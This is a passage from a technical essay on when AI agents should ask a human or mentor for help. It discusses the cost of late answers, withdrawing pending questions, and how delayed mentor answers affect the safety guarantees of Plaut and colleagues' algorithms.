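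value(t) ≤ value(0) × (1 − C).

An answer that would have raised the success rate by 40 percentage points at the start can raise it by at most 20 once C is one-half. The paper defines C as a share of the actions so far, but a share of the whole task makes more sense. Otherwise, if the first action depended on the answer, C would already be 1, and an answer at the second action could not help.

An agent can limit this loss by asking early and doing work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits. The agents in the study didn't ask early on their own. Each ran 100 sessions on a third benchmark. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through its work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

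### Withdrawing a question while it waits

An agent that finds the answer itself should withdraw its question, so that nobody spends time on it and no outdated instruction arrives later. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes this option in a mathematical model of several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks one piece of information. At each step, it can search for that information, do other work, or wait, and it can submit a question to the person at any time. At each step, the person is available with probability a and answers at most one question. A question stays pending until the person answers it or the agent finds the information and withdraws the question, which carries no further penalty.

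Consider an agent that has no other work left and has already asked. If the person is unavailable, the agent should keep searching as long as

q (η + w/a) > c,

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each step of delay, and c is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the person's time and an average wait of 1/a steps. With η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should search as long as its chance of success is above about 3%.

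An agent that can withdraw its questions can benefit from asking sooner. In one example, the agent has one unit of other work to do, and a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer. If the agent can't search after asking, its best plan is to search first and ask only if the search fails. The expected cost is then 3.60, and the probability that the person has to answer is 0.50. If the agent can withdraw the question, it should ask immediately, then do its other work while it waits for the answer if the person is available, and search if not. This lowers the expected cost to 3.55 but raises the probability that the person has to answer to 0.75.

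In this model, the missing information never changes and every answer is correct, so Wang and colleagues don't study questions that become outdated before the person answers. A system could use the same mechanism to withdraw a question when the state it concerns has changed too much, and submit a new one if the agent still needs help. Each new question would interrupt the person again, so the rule shouldn't be too sensitive to small changes.

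### Guarantees for agents that ask a mentor

Late answers matter most when a mistake is irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can't safely learn by trial and error but can ask a mentor what to do. The paper proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks more and more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, the agent's extra risk over the whole run can go to zero as the run gets longer, even as its questions become rarer.

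*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to MDPs in which the agent must also earn reward and may be unable to return to earlier states. The agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor goes to zero as the run gets longer.

Both guarantees assume that the answer arrives immediately. In the 2024 model, the agent asks, learns the mentor's action for the current state and receives the result of that action, all in one step. In the 2025 model, the agent sees the state, decides whether to ask, sees the answer and only then acts.

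In the 2025 algorithm, the agent asks the mentor what to do in unfamiliar states and follows the answer. If the answer came late, the agent could carry out an instruction that no longer fits its situation. In familiar states, the agent acts on its existing prediction of what the mentor would do, and sometimes asks at random only to improve its predictions. A delay in those answers would slow learning but would not make the agent follow an outdated instruction.

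Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor recommends in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. They call this local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at this step after action a in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. The assumption is that, for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

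where L is a constant.

They don't apply this to late answers, but a bound follows from it. Suppose the agent asks in state s′ and the answer arrives d steps later, when it is in state s. If the state moves by at most b per step, the two states are at most b × d apart. By the assumption, obeying the late answer instead of a fresh one adds at most

L × b × d

to the risk of catastrophe at that step. With L = 0.5, b = 0.01 and d = 4, this is 0.02. In the guessing game, counting a wrong answer as a catastrophe, L and b are both 1 if the states are one unit apart. The bound for a one-step delay is then 1, which rules nothing out, and an agent that obeys the literal answer does lose 0.9 when p = 0.9.

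This inference covers one answer, but the added risks can build up over a run. In the 2025 algorithm, the number of questions from unfamiliar states can grow as T^(n/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of state dimensions. For n = 1 and T = 10,000, that is about 100 questions, ignoring constants. If the bound on the added risk is 0.02 per question, the bounds add up to 2 and no longer guarantee anything. For this argument to preserve the original guarantee, the drift during the delay, b × d, would have to shrink towards zero as runs got longer.

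The bound also leaves out what the agent does while it waits. The agent spends d steps in unfamiliar states without help, and any of its actions there could be an irreversible mistake. A robot arm can usually stop until the answer arrives, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop. An agent that can't wait safely needs to ask before it reaches an unfamiliar state.

If the agent can see its current state when the answer arrives, it doesn't need to know b or d. It can measure how far it is from the state in which it asked, and the added risk is at most L times that distance. It could follow the answer if the distance is small and ask again if it is large. The agent would then accept an old answer if the state has hardly changed, and reject a recent one after a sudden jump. For the cutoff, it could use the threshold that the 2025 algorithm uses to decide whether a state is familiar, T^(−1/(n+1)).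 For n = 1 and T = 10,000, the threshold is 0.01. With b = 0.01, an answer that is one step late always passes, while one that is four steps late passes only if the state has moved by no more than 0.01, when it could have moved by up to 0.04.

The distance has to reflect danger, and a distance computed from raw sensor readings may not. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, a spot of 3.1 millimetres would have to count as very different from one of 3. Similarly, a person stepping into a corridor may change only a small part of the robot's camera image, but the robot has to treat this as a large change when deciding whether to obey an earlier answer to drive ahead.
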